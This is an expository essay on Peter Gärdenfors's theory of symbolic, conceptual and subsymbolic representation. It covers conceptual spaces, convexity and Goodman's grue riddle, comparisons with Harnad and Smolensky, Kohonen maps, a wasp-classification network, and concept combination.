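# Peter Gärdenfors's three levels of representation: symbolic, conceptual and subsymbolic

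## What are the three levels, and how do they fit together?

Peter Gärdenfors is a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, now an emeritus professor at Lund University. He worked on logic, decision theory and AI programming before turning to the study of concepts. In his theory, a mind holds information at three levels, and concepts form at the middle level, where information is represented geometrically.

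When Gärdenfors worked out the theory, around 1990, two approaches dominated cognitive science, the study of thinking in people, other animals and machines. The older was the symbolic approach, whose classic texts come from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later defended. As Gärdenfors summarizes it in *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, the mind turns sensory input into sentences of an inner language, draws logical consequences from them, and turns the results into speech or other behaviour. The rules of inference depend only on the form of the symbols, not on their meaning. A program that holds "all ravens are black" and "Bo is a raven" can derive "Bo is black" with no information about what a raven is.

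Connectionism models cognition with networks of simple connected units. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes how they work. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a numerical weight. The influence of unit i on unit j is the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection from i to j. In one large class of networks, unit j adds up these influences and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f, so that a_j = f(Σ w_ij a_i). The network's knowledge is stored in its weights, and it learns from examples by changing them. Smolensky remarked that the approach had grown from an obscure cult into a movement in about five years.

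Gärdenfors thinks the symbolic and subsymbolic approaches deal with cognition at different levels, although writers on both sides often presented them as rivals. He also thinks both miss something in between. The symbolic approach names basic concepts without modelling them, while a network often represents them only implicitly in its activity.

He reached this view in stages. *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), first presented at two conferences in April 1987, contrasted a geometric way of representing knowledge with the language-based one. *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (1992) set out the full three-level scheme. According to Lund University Cognitive Science's *Bibliography*, that text began as a Lund research report and was published in a collected volume in 1994. The *Bibliography* dates the paper on symbolic, conceptual and subconceptual representations to 1997. *Conceptual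 spaces* (2000) presented the theory at book length and proposed the middle level as a bridge between the other two. The 1992 report uses "linguistic" where the later texts use "symbolic", and many other writers call the lowest level "subsymbolic".

### One observation, three levels

The 1992 report is about induction, the step from observed cases to a generalisation. Gärdenfors starts by asking what an observation is, a question he thinks philosophers of science had mostly skipped. He gives three answers, one for each level.

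Take a ripe tomato. On the symbolic level, the observation is a sentence, "x is red", in a language whose basic predicates already have their meanings. On the conceptual level, it is the assignment of the tomato to a location, a single point in a space of colours. On the subconceptual level, it is the raw input to a set of receptors, before anything has sorted that input into colours or words. For a person, these receptors are the light-sensitive cells of the eye; for a machine, they could be measuring instruments. (Gärdenfors himself uses the red object only for the two upper levels, but his definition of the lowest one supplies the rest.)

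The amount of detail falls from level to level. Light can mix wavelengths in endlessly many ways. The 1997 paper quotes the psychologist Charles Gallistel, who says that the colour-sensitive cells of the retina reduce a spectrum with infinitely many dimensions to a representation with three. A point in colour space therefore holds much less detail than the light that produced it, but much more than the sentence "x is red", because a language has a limited number of colour words. Two tomatoes of slightly different reds occupy different points, yet "x is red" is true of both.

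Gärdenfors avoids calling the three levels ways of *describing* an observation. Describing already takes place in language, so the word would assume from the start that observations are represented at the symbolic level.

### What a conceptual space is

A conceptual space consists of quality dimensions, the respects in which things can be alike or different. Gärdenfors says he has no exhaustive definition of a quality dimension, but his examples include temperature, weight, brightness, pitch, height, width and depth. Some dimensions, such as those of social relations, have no sense organ behind them. He uses the word "dimension" literally, to mean that each one has a mathematical structure. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, because weight can't be negative. Time in modern science is a line that runs infinitely in both directions, though some cultures treat it as a circle. Even a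 classification into separate species has a rough geometry. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, measures the distance between two species by the length of the path that connects them on the evolutionary tree, so whales are closer to rats than to fish.

Dimensions that belong together form a domain. Colour, the standard example, has three dimensions, usually given as hue, saturation and brightness. The 1992 report describes a conceptual space for each domain of concepts, while the 2004 article uses the term more loosely, for any collection of one or more dimensions.

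Given the dimensions, an object is a point, that is, a list of values ⟨d₁, …, dₙ⟩ with one value for each dimension. The closer two points lie, the more similar the objects are. Orange is nearer to yellow than to blue, and Gärdenfors thinks it makes equally good sense to place the taste of a walnut nearer to a hazelnut than to popcorn. A property is a region, as red is a region of colour space, and a tomato is red because its point lies inside that region. One point can lie in many regions, so an object can have many properties without any list of sentences about it. A concept may be a single region or a set of properties from several domains, as "apple" might combine regions of colour, shape and taste. For natural properties, Gärdenfors adds that the region must be convex, with no gaps or dents, a condition that matters mainly for his account of induction.

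The definitions leave much empirical work to be done. Ordinary straight-line distance is the simplest measure of similarity, but it may not be the right one for tastes or faces. By 2004 Gärdenfors conceded that researchers had found the geometry of almost no domains outside perception, and the correct measure of distance only in rare cases.

In the 2004 article he separates phenomenal dimensions, which describe how things look or feel to someone in perception or memory, from scientific dimensions, which belong to a theory. Newtonian mechanics uses eight scientific dimensions: three for space, one for time, one for mass and three for force. The colour space in the tomato example is phenomenal. Its distances reflect how similar two colours look to people, so researchers have to establish them through experiments on perception and can't derive them from the physics of light alone.

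Some phenomenal dimensions, such as colour and pitch, are probably innate, while others are learned. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they start to treat the two as separate dimensions only at about five. Gärdenfors sees Newton's separation of mass from weight as the same kind of step.

### How each level computes

In the 1997 paper, Gärdenfors gives each level its own style of computation. Symbolic systems follow rules, as when a theorem prover applies axioms or a parser applies a grammar. Many such programs search a tree of possibilities. A symbolic program can derive "x is ripe" from "x is a red tomato" and the rule that red tomatoes are ripe.

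On the conceptual level, a system calculates with vectors, which are lists of coordinates. It could answer the same question by computing how far the tomato's point lies from the points for a typical ripe tomato and a typical unripe one, then choosing the nearer.

Networks on the subconceptual level behave as dynamical systems, which have a set of possible states and equations that describe how the system moves from one state to the next. Activity spreads quickly from unit to unit, while learning slowly adjusts the weights. No central processor directs either process. Each unit obeys a simple formula, but Gärdenfors does not count that as rule following in the symbolic sense, where the rules are explicit and govern whole expressions.

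The subsymbolic level is easy to confuse with the conceptual level because connectionists also speak of vectors. Gärdenfors warns that the word has a different meaning at each level. A network's activation vector has one entry for every unit, perhaps thousands, and carries noise and redundant input along with the useful information. A vector in a conceptual space has a handful of entries, each a value on a quality dimension.

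The three approaches differ in what their elements represent, even though an ordinary computer can run all three kinds of calculation. Smolensky had already answered a version of the objection that this makes the differences superficial. When a conventional program simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and weights, not for tomatoes or redness.

### One system, three perspectives

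The 1992 report calls the levels "three perspectives on one and the same system", so Gärdenfors is not committed to three separate mechanisms in the head. The 1997 paper explains how one system could be described in all three ways. On a fast timescale, the units of a network pass activity to one another. Over longer periods, the same network may show stable, slowly changing features, which can include a small number of dimensions along which it arranges its input. Viewed at that scale, the system is a conceptual space. Symbols can then refer to regions of the space, and symbolic inference becomes a further pattern in the same underlying process. Gärdenfors adds that a quality dimension is a modelling tool and need not correspond to any particular piece of brain tissue.

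He also gives the levels a rough evolutionary order. For the simplest animals, only a subconceptual description is meaningful. Mammals and birds clearly form and learn concepts, which he thinks the conceptual level models best. Humans are the only animals in which he finds thinking that clearly consists of manipulating symbols by rule, though he leaves open whether other primates can do it. The BJKS Podcast interview *Peter Gärdenfors* includes his examples. A simple organism moves towards more glucose, and a butterfly follows a trail of scent, without needing a concept. Mammals and birds learn to tell food from non-food and predators from harmless animals. Vervet monkeys have distinct alarm calls for eagles, leopards and pythons, but he considers these too simple to be symbols. He holds that no animal can have the conceptual level without the subconceptual one.

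The evolutionary order is only rough. The 2004 article also quotes Gallistel on experimental evidence that even insects have metric maps of their surroundings. A metric map is a space with distances, which is what Gärdenfors means by a conceptual representation, so at least some insects seem to belong at a higher level than the butterfly example suggests. The evolutionary story is also hard to square with the idea that the levels are perspectives. If a level is only a way of looking at a system, it is not obvious how an animal could lack one. The two ideas are compatible if a level counts as present only where a description in its terms explains something that the finer description does not. Gärdenfors's remark about "meaningful" description suggests this reading, though he offers no test for when a description is meaningful.

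### Harnad's three levels and Smolensky's two

Others have divided the mind into similar levels, but their different terms can mislead readers of the original works. The table shows how Gärdenfors matches these terms to his own.

| Gärdenfors | Harnad | Smolensky |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic level (1992: linguistic) | Symbolic representation | "Conceptual level" |
| Conceptual level | Categorical representation | No separate level |
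| Subconceptual level | Iconic representation | "Subconceptual level" |

The psychologist Stevan Harnad arrived at three levels by studying how people categorise things. In *Category Induction and Representation*, Harnad (1987) uses the example of mushrooms. An iconic representation is a close analogue of the pattern on the sense organs, and people use it to judge whether two mushrooms look the same. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate mushrooms from toadstools, and it has a name. Symbolic representations combine these names into sentences. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

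Gärdenfors heard of Harnad's theory when his own article was almost finished, and he saw a clear correspondence between the two. He claims two advantages for his own account. First, Harnad gives the categorical level no definite structure, whereas a conceptual space yields testable predictions about categories. Second, Harnad treats the levels as separate systems, one resting on another, whereas Gärdenfors treats them as levels of a single system.

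Both points are fair to Harnad's text, which describes three representational systems and offers no procedure for finding the right features. But the match in the middle row is looser than Gärdenfors suggests, because Harnad assigns judgements of similarity to the iconic level, while Gärdenfors's conceptual level is meant to represent similarity. They also disagree about what a category is. Harnad argues that error-free sorting must rest on some set of features sufficient for membership, whereas Gärdenfors expects categories to have better and worse examples, with the best near the centre of a region.

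Smolensky and Gärdenfors disagree about whether there is a middle level at all. Smolensky pairs the symbolic approach with the conceptual level and connectionism with the subconceptual level. (He places a neural level lower still, since he does not think connectionist models describe real neurons.) Gärdenfors objects that this conflates the symbolic and conceptual levels. Smolensky deliberately confined the symbolic side to the view of Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in which symbols stand for the concepts people consciously use. On that view, whatever is conceptual is already symbolic, so there is no separate level for concepts with a geometric form.

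Yet Smolensky needed something like a conceptual level. He noted that the vectors in connectionist models, unlike symbols, lie in a space where some are close together and others far apart. He also asked for mathematical tools that would recover such vectors from people's similarity judgements. Gärdenfors takes these passages as evidence that two levels are too few, because the words "red" and "orange", as symbols, are no nearer to each other than "red" and "Tuesday", and a unit-by-unit description is too fine to show which few dimensions matter.

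Smolensky could accept Gärdenfors's geometry and still reject an extra level between symbols and activations. His vectors belong to the subconceptual level. He holds that a theory of intuitive thinking can generally be complete, formal and precise only at that level, and that higher-level accounts are approximations. To justify the extra level, Gärdenfors has to show that a low-dimensional space explains some things about concepts better than either the symbols above it or the activations below it.

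## Why does he think symbols alone cannot explain induction?

To justify the conceptual level, Gärdenfors needs something that symbols can't explain, and his main example is induction. People generalise from very few observations, often with great confidence, but they do so selectively. Gärdenfors argues that rules for manipulating sentences cannot account for this selectiveness. He starts from two puzzles that philosophers encountered when they tried to turn induction into a branch of logic.

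### Ravens and emeralds

The logical positivists were early twentieth-century philosophers who wanted to base science on observation and formal logic. They treated an observation as a sentence, in which basic predicates such as "black" and "raven" stood for observable properties and needed no further analysis. The simplest rule of induction for such a language is that each instance of a generalisation gives it some support, so a black raven supports "all ravens are black".

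The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that this rule has odd results. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and evidence for a sentence should also be evidence for any equivalent sentence. A white shoe is a non-black thing that is not a raven, so it supports the claim that all ravens are black. A person could therefore gather evidence about ravens without looking at any birds. Hempel accepted this conclusion and thought it only seemed paradoxical.

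Nelson Goodman posed his "new riddle of induction" in 1955 using an invented predicate, "grue". It applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the first implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

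Which predicate looks simple depends on the language one starts with, so one cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. If a language starts with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" has the two colours swapped, then "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. A thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. Goodman's own answer was that people project "green" onto new cases because it has a record of successful use, which he called entrenchment.

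Gärdenfors argues that both puzzles arise because logical rules apply to every predicate in the same way, so "non-raven" has the same standing as "raven", and "grue" the same standing as "green". People distinguish between such predicates when they reason inductively, so there must be some non-logical way of telling which ones can be used in an induction. The philosopher W. V. Quine had looked for it in natural kinds, groups of things that are really alike, but could not define similarity in logical terms. Gärdenfors takes up Quine's idea, but argues that people can only generalise over properties their minds can grasp, so it isn't enough for natural properties to exist in the world.

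### A program that learns about cards

Gärdenfors thinks AI researchers of the 1980s had inherited positivism's problem, even though they did not defend positivism. In his example, taken from Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson's 1987 textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a program has to work out the rule behind a class of playing cards.

The program starts with some cards that belong to the class, some that don't, a list of predicates that the rule may use, and a restriction on the rule's logical form. The list might include only "numbered", "face", "black" and "red", and leave out "bent" and "played with the left hand". The restriction might be that the rule can join predicates only with "and". The program keeps every permitted rule that fits all the cards in the class and none of the others, and discards any that new cards contradict.

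In a made-up example, the four of spades belongs to the class, which leaves "numbered", "black" and "numbered and black" as possible rules. The jack of spades does not belong, so the program drops "black". The seven of hearts does belong, so the program also drops "numbered and black" and concludes that the class contains the numbered cards.

The list could also include a predicate that is true of numbered cards dealt before midnight and of face cards dealt later. If all three cards were dealt before midnight, this predicate fits them as well as "numbered" does, and nothing in the procedure counts against it. Only the person who writes the list can keep such predicates out. In Gärdenfors's view, much of the inductive work is done in choosing the predicates, before the program starts.

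He also points out, in a footnote, that the textbook's general definition of an inductive conclusion is too broad. A hypothesis qualifies if it is consistent with the background theory and the data, and if theory and hypothesis together imply the data. If the theory implies that the deck has 52 cards, then the hypothesis "either the deck does not have 52 cards, or the data are true" meets both conditions, even though it generalises nothing.

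Gärdenfors agrees with Genesereth and Nilsson that induction is a form of concept formation, but objects that they deal only with combining predicates and not with the more important question of how a learner acquires the basic ones. He concludes that the symbolic approach allows "no creative inductions, no genuinely new knowledge, and no conceptual discoveries". This goes too far, because Kepler's conclusion that planets move in ellipses was new knowledge even though "planet" and "ellipse" were both old words. Gärdenfors is right, though, that recombining basic predicates, as a program like Genesereth and Nilsson's does, doesn't explain where those predicates came from.

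The 1997 paper adds a similar difficulty from planning, called the frame problem. A robot that reasons with sentences needs information about what each of its actions changes and what it leaves unchanged. If it pushes a red block across a table, the block's position changes, but its colour, its weight and the position of a nearby lamp don't. In a plain logical language, someone has to write all of this down. With 20 actions and 100 properties, that could take up to 2,000 statements, most of them about properties that stay the same.

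Gärdenfors suggests sorting the information into domains. Pushing the block is a change in the spatial domain, so the robot can leave the colour and weight values as they are without consulting a rule for each. He offers this only as a possible direction for a solution, and it is incomplete because many actions affect more than one domain. Heating an iron bar changes its temperature, its length and eventually its colour, so the robot would still need to know which domains affect one another. A programmer could also sort sentences by domain, but would have to supply the groupings, like the list of card predicates, because a logical language doesn't provide them.

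### Convexity as a filter

Gärdenfors's own criterion for choosing predicates, (C), allows a property in an induction only if it corresponds to a convex region of the underlying conceptual space. A region is convex if, for any two of its points, every point between them also belongs to it. If "between" means "on the straight line joining them", then whenever x and y are in a convex region, so is λx + (1 − λ)y for every λ from 0 to 1. Gärdenfors proposes convexity as a necessary condition and adds that it may not be sufficient.

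According to his later summaries, the 1990 article used this criterion to solve many of the riddles that arise on the symbolic level. An example, with illustrative numbers that are not from Gärdenfors, shows how it excludes "grue". One dimension is hue, with green from 0 to 1 and blue from 1 to 2, and the other is time, with the switch at 0. The point (0.5, −2) is grue because it is green before the switch. The point (1.9, 1) is also grue because it is blue after the switch. The point halfway between them, (1.2, −0.5), is blue before the switch and therefore not grue, so the grue region isn't convex. It consists of two rectangles that touch only at a corner. The green region is a single strip that runs through all times, so it is convex.

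The time dimension here is the time of observation, whereas Goodman's definition depends on when someone first examines the object. Scorzato notes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Gärdenfors made the same change in 1990, and agrees that it leaves the core of the argument intact.

Convexity handles the raven puzzle less neatly. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, a dissertation on Gärdenfors's theory, observes that "non-black" is presumably a convex region. Black lies at one end of the brightness dimension, and the region left after cutting off an end can still be convex. This doesn't refute convexity as a necessary condition, but it does mean that convexity alone can't exclude "non-black". "Non-raven" is easier to exclude. If ravens occupy a patch in the middle of a space of birds, a line from a smaller bird to a larger one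 can pass through them, so the non-ravens do not form a convex region. (C) would then stop the white shoe from counting as evidence, because the sentence it illustrates contains a forbidden property.

Gärdenfors uses vowels as evidence that human categories are convex. A vowel has a basic frequency and several higher ones, called formants, and the first two formants are generally enough to identify it. Each spoken vowel can therefore be represented as a point in a two-dimensional space. In 1961 Grant Fairbanks and Grubb published a study of how people produce and recognise the vowels of "General American" speech. They plotted samples that the speakers themselves approved, samples that 75% of listeners identified correctly, and the most representative of the samples that listeners identified most readily. Gärdenfors reports that all three kinds form convex regions for the different vowels.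 He conjectures that vowels form convex regions in every language, although languages divide the space differently.

People had vowel categories long before anyone knew about formants. Scientists later discovered these dimensions and found that the existing categories made geometric sense in them. But Gärdenfors reads the convexity off a diagram with logarithmic axes, and a region can be convex on logarithmic axes but not on linear ones. He has some independent reason to accept that scale, since his 1997 paper notes that the inner ear maps frequency roughly logarithmically. (C) would also need evidence that people refuse to generalise over non-convex regions, which the study does not provide.

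### What fixes the dimensions?

Whether a region is convex depends on the dimensions, and other dimensions can make "grue" convex. The example above could use a new scale in place of hue, equal to the hue before the switch and to 2 minus the hue after it. On this scale, everything grue lies between 0 and 1 at all times. The two grue points become (0.5, −2) and (0.1, 1), and their midpoint, (0.3, −0.5), is also grue. Green now falls into two pieces instead, so Goodman's problem about languages also arises for spaces.

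Gärdenfors recognised this problem. In passages Scholz quotes, he called the choice between competing spaces a "metaproblem" of induction in his 1990 article, and in his 2000 book he raised the worry that anyone could pick a space to make "her favorite properties come out natural". His main answer is that people don't pick their spaces, because evolution has shaped the dimensions they are probably born with, such as colour. Here he follows Quine, who remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they can reproduce.

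He has another reply, based on experiments. Psychologists can recover dimensions from people's judgements of similarity with a method called multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distances between them match the judgements as closely as possible. The altered scale would place a green emerald seen just before the switch at 0.5 and an identical one seen just after it at 1.5. If people thought in terms of this scale, they would find the two stones as different as green and blue, which presumably nobody would. Similarity judgements can therefore rule out the grue scale as a description of human thinking, though they can't show that the human scale is the right one for predicting the colour of emeralds.

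This also gives Gärdenfors an answer to a defender of the symbolic approach who proposes storing a list of approved predicates. Such a list would exclude "grue" too, but someone would have to extend it for every new predicate, and it would not explain why any predicate was approved. A few dimensions determine whether endlessly many predicates are acceptable, and experiments can show that the dimensions are wrong.

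However, some dimensions, such as volume and mass, are not innate. Gärdenfors regards discovering a dimension as a much more advanced kind of induction than forming a concept within a given space. Criterion (C) does not help with this, because it only sorts regions once the dimensions are in place. He acknowledges that the origin of dimensions is a fundamental problem and looks for an answer on the subconceptual level.

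Scorzato tries to justify preferring "green" to "grue" without relying on psychology. Every measurement has a margin of error, and a single direct measurement gives one connected range of values. A thermometer might show 20 degrees, give or take one, but it makes no sense to report one reading as "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone measures an emerald's hue as 0.5, give or take 0.1, at a time too close to the switch for the clock to show whether it has happened. In hue and time, the result is one small box. On the grue scale, it splits into two ranges, one around 0.5 and the other around 1.5. "Grue" can still be measured with a colour detector and a clock, but not directly with the same precision.

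This gives Gärdenfors a reason, independent of how human minds happen to work, to prefer some dimensions. The reason is limited, though, because Scorzato concedes that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. Scorzato also finds convexity both too strong and too weak as a general test of scientific laws. It is too strong because physics depends on things nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, for which the choice of distances is arbitrary. It is also too weak, since a theory made up of a crude rule and a long list of exceptions can be absurd even if it uses only convex properties. Scorzato therefore adds a measure of how complex a theory's assumptions are. These objections weaken (C) more as a rule for science than as an account of how people generalise about fruit or birds.

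### Describing induction and justifying it

Even if (C) correctly describes the properties people generalise over, it may not show that they are right to do so. Scholz makes this objection in a 2024 paper included in the dissertation. He reconstructs Gärdenfors's argument in three steps: the concepts that people project onto new cases are convex, convex concepts have been the most successful ones in reasoning, and they have been successful because they are natural. The last step is meant to provide the justification, which therefore depends on what "natural" means.

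Gärdenfors holds that naturalness belongs to concepts as minds represent them, and that evolution connects those minds to the world. Scholz objects that evolution can favour bad reasoning. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, while one who mistakes a bear for a boulder may die, so selection can favour a habit of seeing animals that aren't there. Gärdenfors could reply that science corrects such errors. But that reply relies on the success of science for justification, which brings him close to Goodman's answer that people keep the predicates that have worked.

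In 2024, Scholz proposed a stronger realism as a remedy, arguing that concepts support reliable induction because they capture the real structure of the world. Otherwise, Scholz argued, the success of science would be a miracle. In the dissertation's introduction, Scholz retreats from that position towards pragmatism, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one explanation the best, though the objection to relying on evolution remains.

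In a 2025 paper in the same dissertation, Scholz and Vosgerau separate two problems that philosophers often treat as one. The problem of abundance is that there are far too many possible predicates, so reasoning needs a short list. The problem of objectivity is that the predicates on the list should pick out real features of the world. Scholz and Vosgerau think Gärdenfors has made real progress on abundance, with criteria that experiments can test. They call this "cognitive sparseness" and deny that it amounts to naturalness. In their clearest example, a fictional kind, the concept of an orc is probably as convex and as easy to process as the concept of a dog, so the theory would count orcs as a natural kind.

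Since (C) is only a necessary condition, the orcs do not contradict it. They are a problem for the later version of the theory, where Igor Douven and Gärdenfors add principles of efficient design to try to make the conditions sufficient. Scholz and Vosgerau would address this problem with Vosgerau's "ecological empiricism", which grounds concepts in stable connections between what people do and what they then perceive. Scientific measurement is the most careful way of finding such connections. For example, a rod will not pass sideways through an opening narrower than its length, whatever anyone believes, whereas spaghetti is connected with forks only by custom.

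Gärdenfors can answer that he set out to explain how humans perform induction, and that justifying it is a different task. Scholz quotes him as holding that a metaphysical addition to conceptual spaces "does not improve our understanding of natural kinds". Scorzato partly supports him, arguing that a demand for proof of future success revives David Hume's older problem of whether the past is any guide to the future, which nobody should expect a solution to Goodman's riddle to settle. If the theory aims only to explain human induction, the objections from Scholz and Vosgerau do not undermine most of it. They do count against the 1997 paper's claim that many problems of induction "dissolve into thin air" on the conceptual level. Convexity explains why people find "grue" a strange predicate, but only if their minds already have the right dimensions.

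## What does he think neural networks lack?

Neural networks avoid the problem Gärdenfors finds in symbolic programs because they don't need to be given a list of predicates. They learn their own way of sorting raw input. Gärdenfors therefore turns to them to explain where learned quality dimensions come from, which criterion (C) does not explain. He thinks a network can find such dimensions but denies that this makes the conceptual level unnecessary.

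### How a Kohonen map finds dimensions

The main difficulty at the subconceptual level is that receptors deliver too much information with too little structure. One remedy Gärdenfors considers is Roger Shepard's version of multidimensional scaling, which starts from a ranking of the distances between n items. Any such ranking fits into a space of n − 1 dimensions. The method removes dimensions until the ranking no longer fits well, and for many kinds of data only two or three remain. But information about which items are more alike must be supplied from the start.

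He pays more attention to the self-organising map, a kind of network that the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen developed and that works directly on the input. A map is a line or grid of units. Each unit has one weight for every input value, so its weights describe a possible input. The weights start out random. When an input x arrives, the network finds the unit c whose weights lie closest to x, normally by straight-line distance. It moves the weights of c towards x, and moves those of c's neighbours on the line or grid by a smaller amount. In the standard rule, the weights w_i of unit i become

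w_i + η h(c, i)(x − w_i),

where η sets the speed of learning, and h(c, i) is largest for the winning unit and falls towards zero for units further along the map. The network repeats this for a large number of inputs.

Suppose a line of three units receives two measurements of a tomato, its redness and its firmness. The units have the weights (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8), and the tomato's values are (0.9, 0.6). The third unit is closest, so it moves halfway towards those values, to (0.85, 0.7). Its neighbour moves a quarter of the way, to (0.6, 0.525), and the first unit doesn't move. Because neighbours move together, they come to respond to similar inputs, and after training the closest unit's position in the line can stand for the whole input. Here one number replaces two, but the same procedure works with hundreds of input values.

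In one of Kohonen's examples, the inputs are random points in a triangle, and the weights of a line of units start out in disorder inside a small circle. After enough inputs, the line winds through the whole triangle, so that no point is far from it. But the line also passes close to itself, so two nearly identical inputs can end up far apart on the map. Kohonen proved, at least for one-dimensional maps, that after infinitely many inputs the map preserves as much of the input's structure as possible.

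Gärdenfors regards the finished map as a kind of conceptual space because it has few dimensions and places similar inputs close together. He adds in his 1997 paper that the brain contains many comparable maps. For example, neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring neurons deeper in the brain, and neurons in parts of the auditory system are arranged by sound frequency.

### The wasp experiment

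Gärdenfors and Christian Balkenius tried this approach on 44 parasitic wasps. Twelve variables described each wasp, and an entomologist had already assigned it to a species. After talking to the entomologist, they put five variables about the proportions of body parts in one group, four about other aspects of body form in another, and three ecological variables in a third. A fourth group held a code for the species name. Each group had its own one-dimensional map.

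The network then learned how the four maps were related. Every unit on one map was connected to every unit on the others, and the strength of each connection reflected how likely the second unit was to be active when the first was. Strengths ran from −1, for units that were never active together, to +1, for units that always were. The strength from one unit to another could differ from the strength in the opposite direction. For example, if all the wasps of one species have long legs, but so do many other wasps, the species name is a better guide to leg length than leg length is to the species. The network could use these connections to complete a partial description, which Gärdenfors counts as inductive inference.

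To test the network, the researchers entered everything about a wasp except its species and compared the network's answer with the entomologist's. With 50 units on each map, the network could learn to classify all 44 wasps correctly, and with 20 units it got 43 right. But these were the same wasps it had trained on. A map with 50 units has enough to give each wasp its own, so the perfect score may be just memorisation. The result with 20 units is a little more informative, because some wasps had to share a unit.

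For wasps outside the training set, Gärdenfors writes only that the species names "seem to have a high degree of validity". He gives no figure and doesn't say how many species the sample contained, so readers can't work out how well guessing would have done. He also considers the method better than numerical taxonomy, an older approach that groups organisms by many equally weighted measurements. In his network, variables gain or lose importance through their influence on the maps. This is a plausible advantage, but he doesn't report a comparison on the same wasps. The experiment shows that such a network can be built and trained, but leaves open whether it generalises.

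### Opaque dimensions

Gärdenfors concedes that even a perfect classification of the wasps may not reveal what the four lines represent. One might correspond to slenderness, or to a mixture of features that has no name. He knows of no general method for finding out, and thinks a future theory of neural networks will have to bridge this gap between the subconceptual and conceptual levels.

Neural networks have become harder to interpret as they have grown. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, give the example of a medical program, which must explain its diagnosis as well as make one. They recommend using conceptual spaces to guide the design of networks. In a radial basis function network, for instance, each unit responds most strongly to one input, and more weakly the further an input lies from it. One can therefore treat the units as prototypes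 and measure how similar a new case is to each. A chimera, a lion with a goat's head, would lie about equally far from the lion unit and the goat unit. This makes the network easier to interpret, but only because its designers chose units with a clear geometric meaning.

In a 2026 paper, *Semantically Deficient Models of Cognition*, Scholz connects the opacity of AI with a problem in cognitive science. The paper's case study is Bayesian modelling, which describes thinking as the updating of probabilities. Scholz proposes a standard for explanations in cognitive science and argues that Bayesian models can meet it by adapting conceptual spaces. Such a space could supply what the wasp network lacked, because each of its dimensions stands for a way in which things can be alike.

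Opacity is a weaker objection if the question is whether the network has a conceptual level. Gärdenfors insists that quality dimensions don't depend on language and that animals use them without words for them, so a researcher's failure to name a dimension is no evidence that the network lacks it. Multidimensional scaling, his preferred way of discovering human dimensions, has the same drawback. Scholz notes that its axes have no interpretation until researchers recognise them as hue, saturation and brightness.

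### Slow learning and built-in domains

In the 1997 paper, Gärdenfors imagines a connectionist asking why anyone needs another level, when Kohonen maps already arrange information along dimensions. He replies that networks do learn similarities, but usually very slowly and only after a great deal of training.

He returned to this point in the BJKS Podcast interview, more than twenty years after *Conceptual spaces* appeared. Children often understand a new word after a couple of examples, he said, whereas a deep learning system may train on 100,000 faces before it can recognise new ones. He expects AI systems and robots to learn much faster if they represent concepts geometrically. He imagined a group of robots on a distant planet, with different sensors and no contact with Earth, that had to form concepts for everything they came across and communicate about it. He thought they would do this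 faster if they used dimensions. He acknowledged that attempts to build such systems were still few and small.

Geometry explains how learning can be fast once a learner has a conceptual space. If the learner stores one typical example of each category and assigns every new item to the category of the nearest example, those examples divide up the whole space. With Euclidean distance, the resulting regions are always convex. But if a child inherits some of the space's dimensions through evolution and acquires others over several years, a fair comparison with a network would have to include all of that preparation. Current AI systems also learn in two stages, with long pretraining on large amounts of data followed by much shorter training on a particular task.

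Engineers can also speed up learning by building structure into a network. Gärdenfors objects that this often means adding information about domains by hand, so the network's construction already presupposes the conceptual level. His own wasp network is a good example, because the entomologist helped decide which measurements belonged together. According to the 1992 report, this is nearly the only decision the user has to make, but sorting information into domains is a large part of what the conceptual level is supposed to do. The objection is weaker against a network that develops an orderly geometry without being given such a grouping.

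### From an activation vector to a point

A network's activation vector differs from a point in a conceptual space in more than its number of entries. Gärdenfors says that distances in a conceptual space are generally simple, while a trained network may use a very complex measure of distance. Two photographs of the same tomato against different backgrounds can produce quite different activation vectors, although the tomato occupies the same point in colour space.

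The two levels can still be related mathematically. Suppose a network represents a food with a vector a of several hundred activations. If some direction v corresponds to sweetness, then the product a · v gives a number for how sweet the food is. Repeating this for saltiness and sourness gives three coordinates, which locate the food in a three-dimensional space of tastes. Gärdenfors describes this kind of move as a jump between levels that greatly reduces the number of dimensions. Whether a network contains such directions, and whether anyone can find them, is an empirical question.

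### Combining concepts

Lieto, Chella and Frixione think networks also lack a good way of combining concepts. They take up Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks don't systematically build complex representations out of simpler ones. Symbolic systems do, but they have trouble with typicality, the fact that some members of a category are better examples than others. For example, a typical pet is furry and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is neither.

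Lieto and colleagues use the example of Pina, a zebra with polka dots, to show the difficulty. In fuzzy logic, a sentence can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If these degrees measured typicality, Pina would score high as a polka-dot zebra, say 0.97, but low as a zebra, say 0.2. But in fuzzy logic, "zebra and polka-dot thing" can never have a higher value than "zebra" alone, so Pina's score as a polka-dot zebra can't exceed 0.2.

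In a conceptual space, the best examples of a concept lie near the centre of its region, and a combined concept is the overlap of two regions. Pina can be far from the centres of both "zebra" and "polka-dot thing" yet close to the centre of their overlap. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so the combined concept still meets criterion (C).

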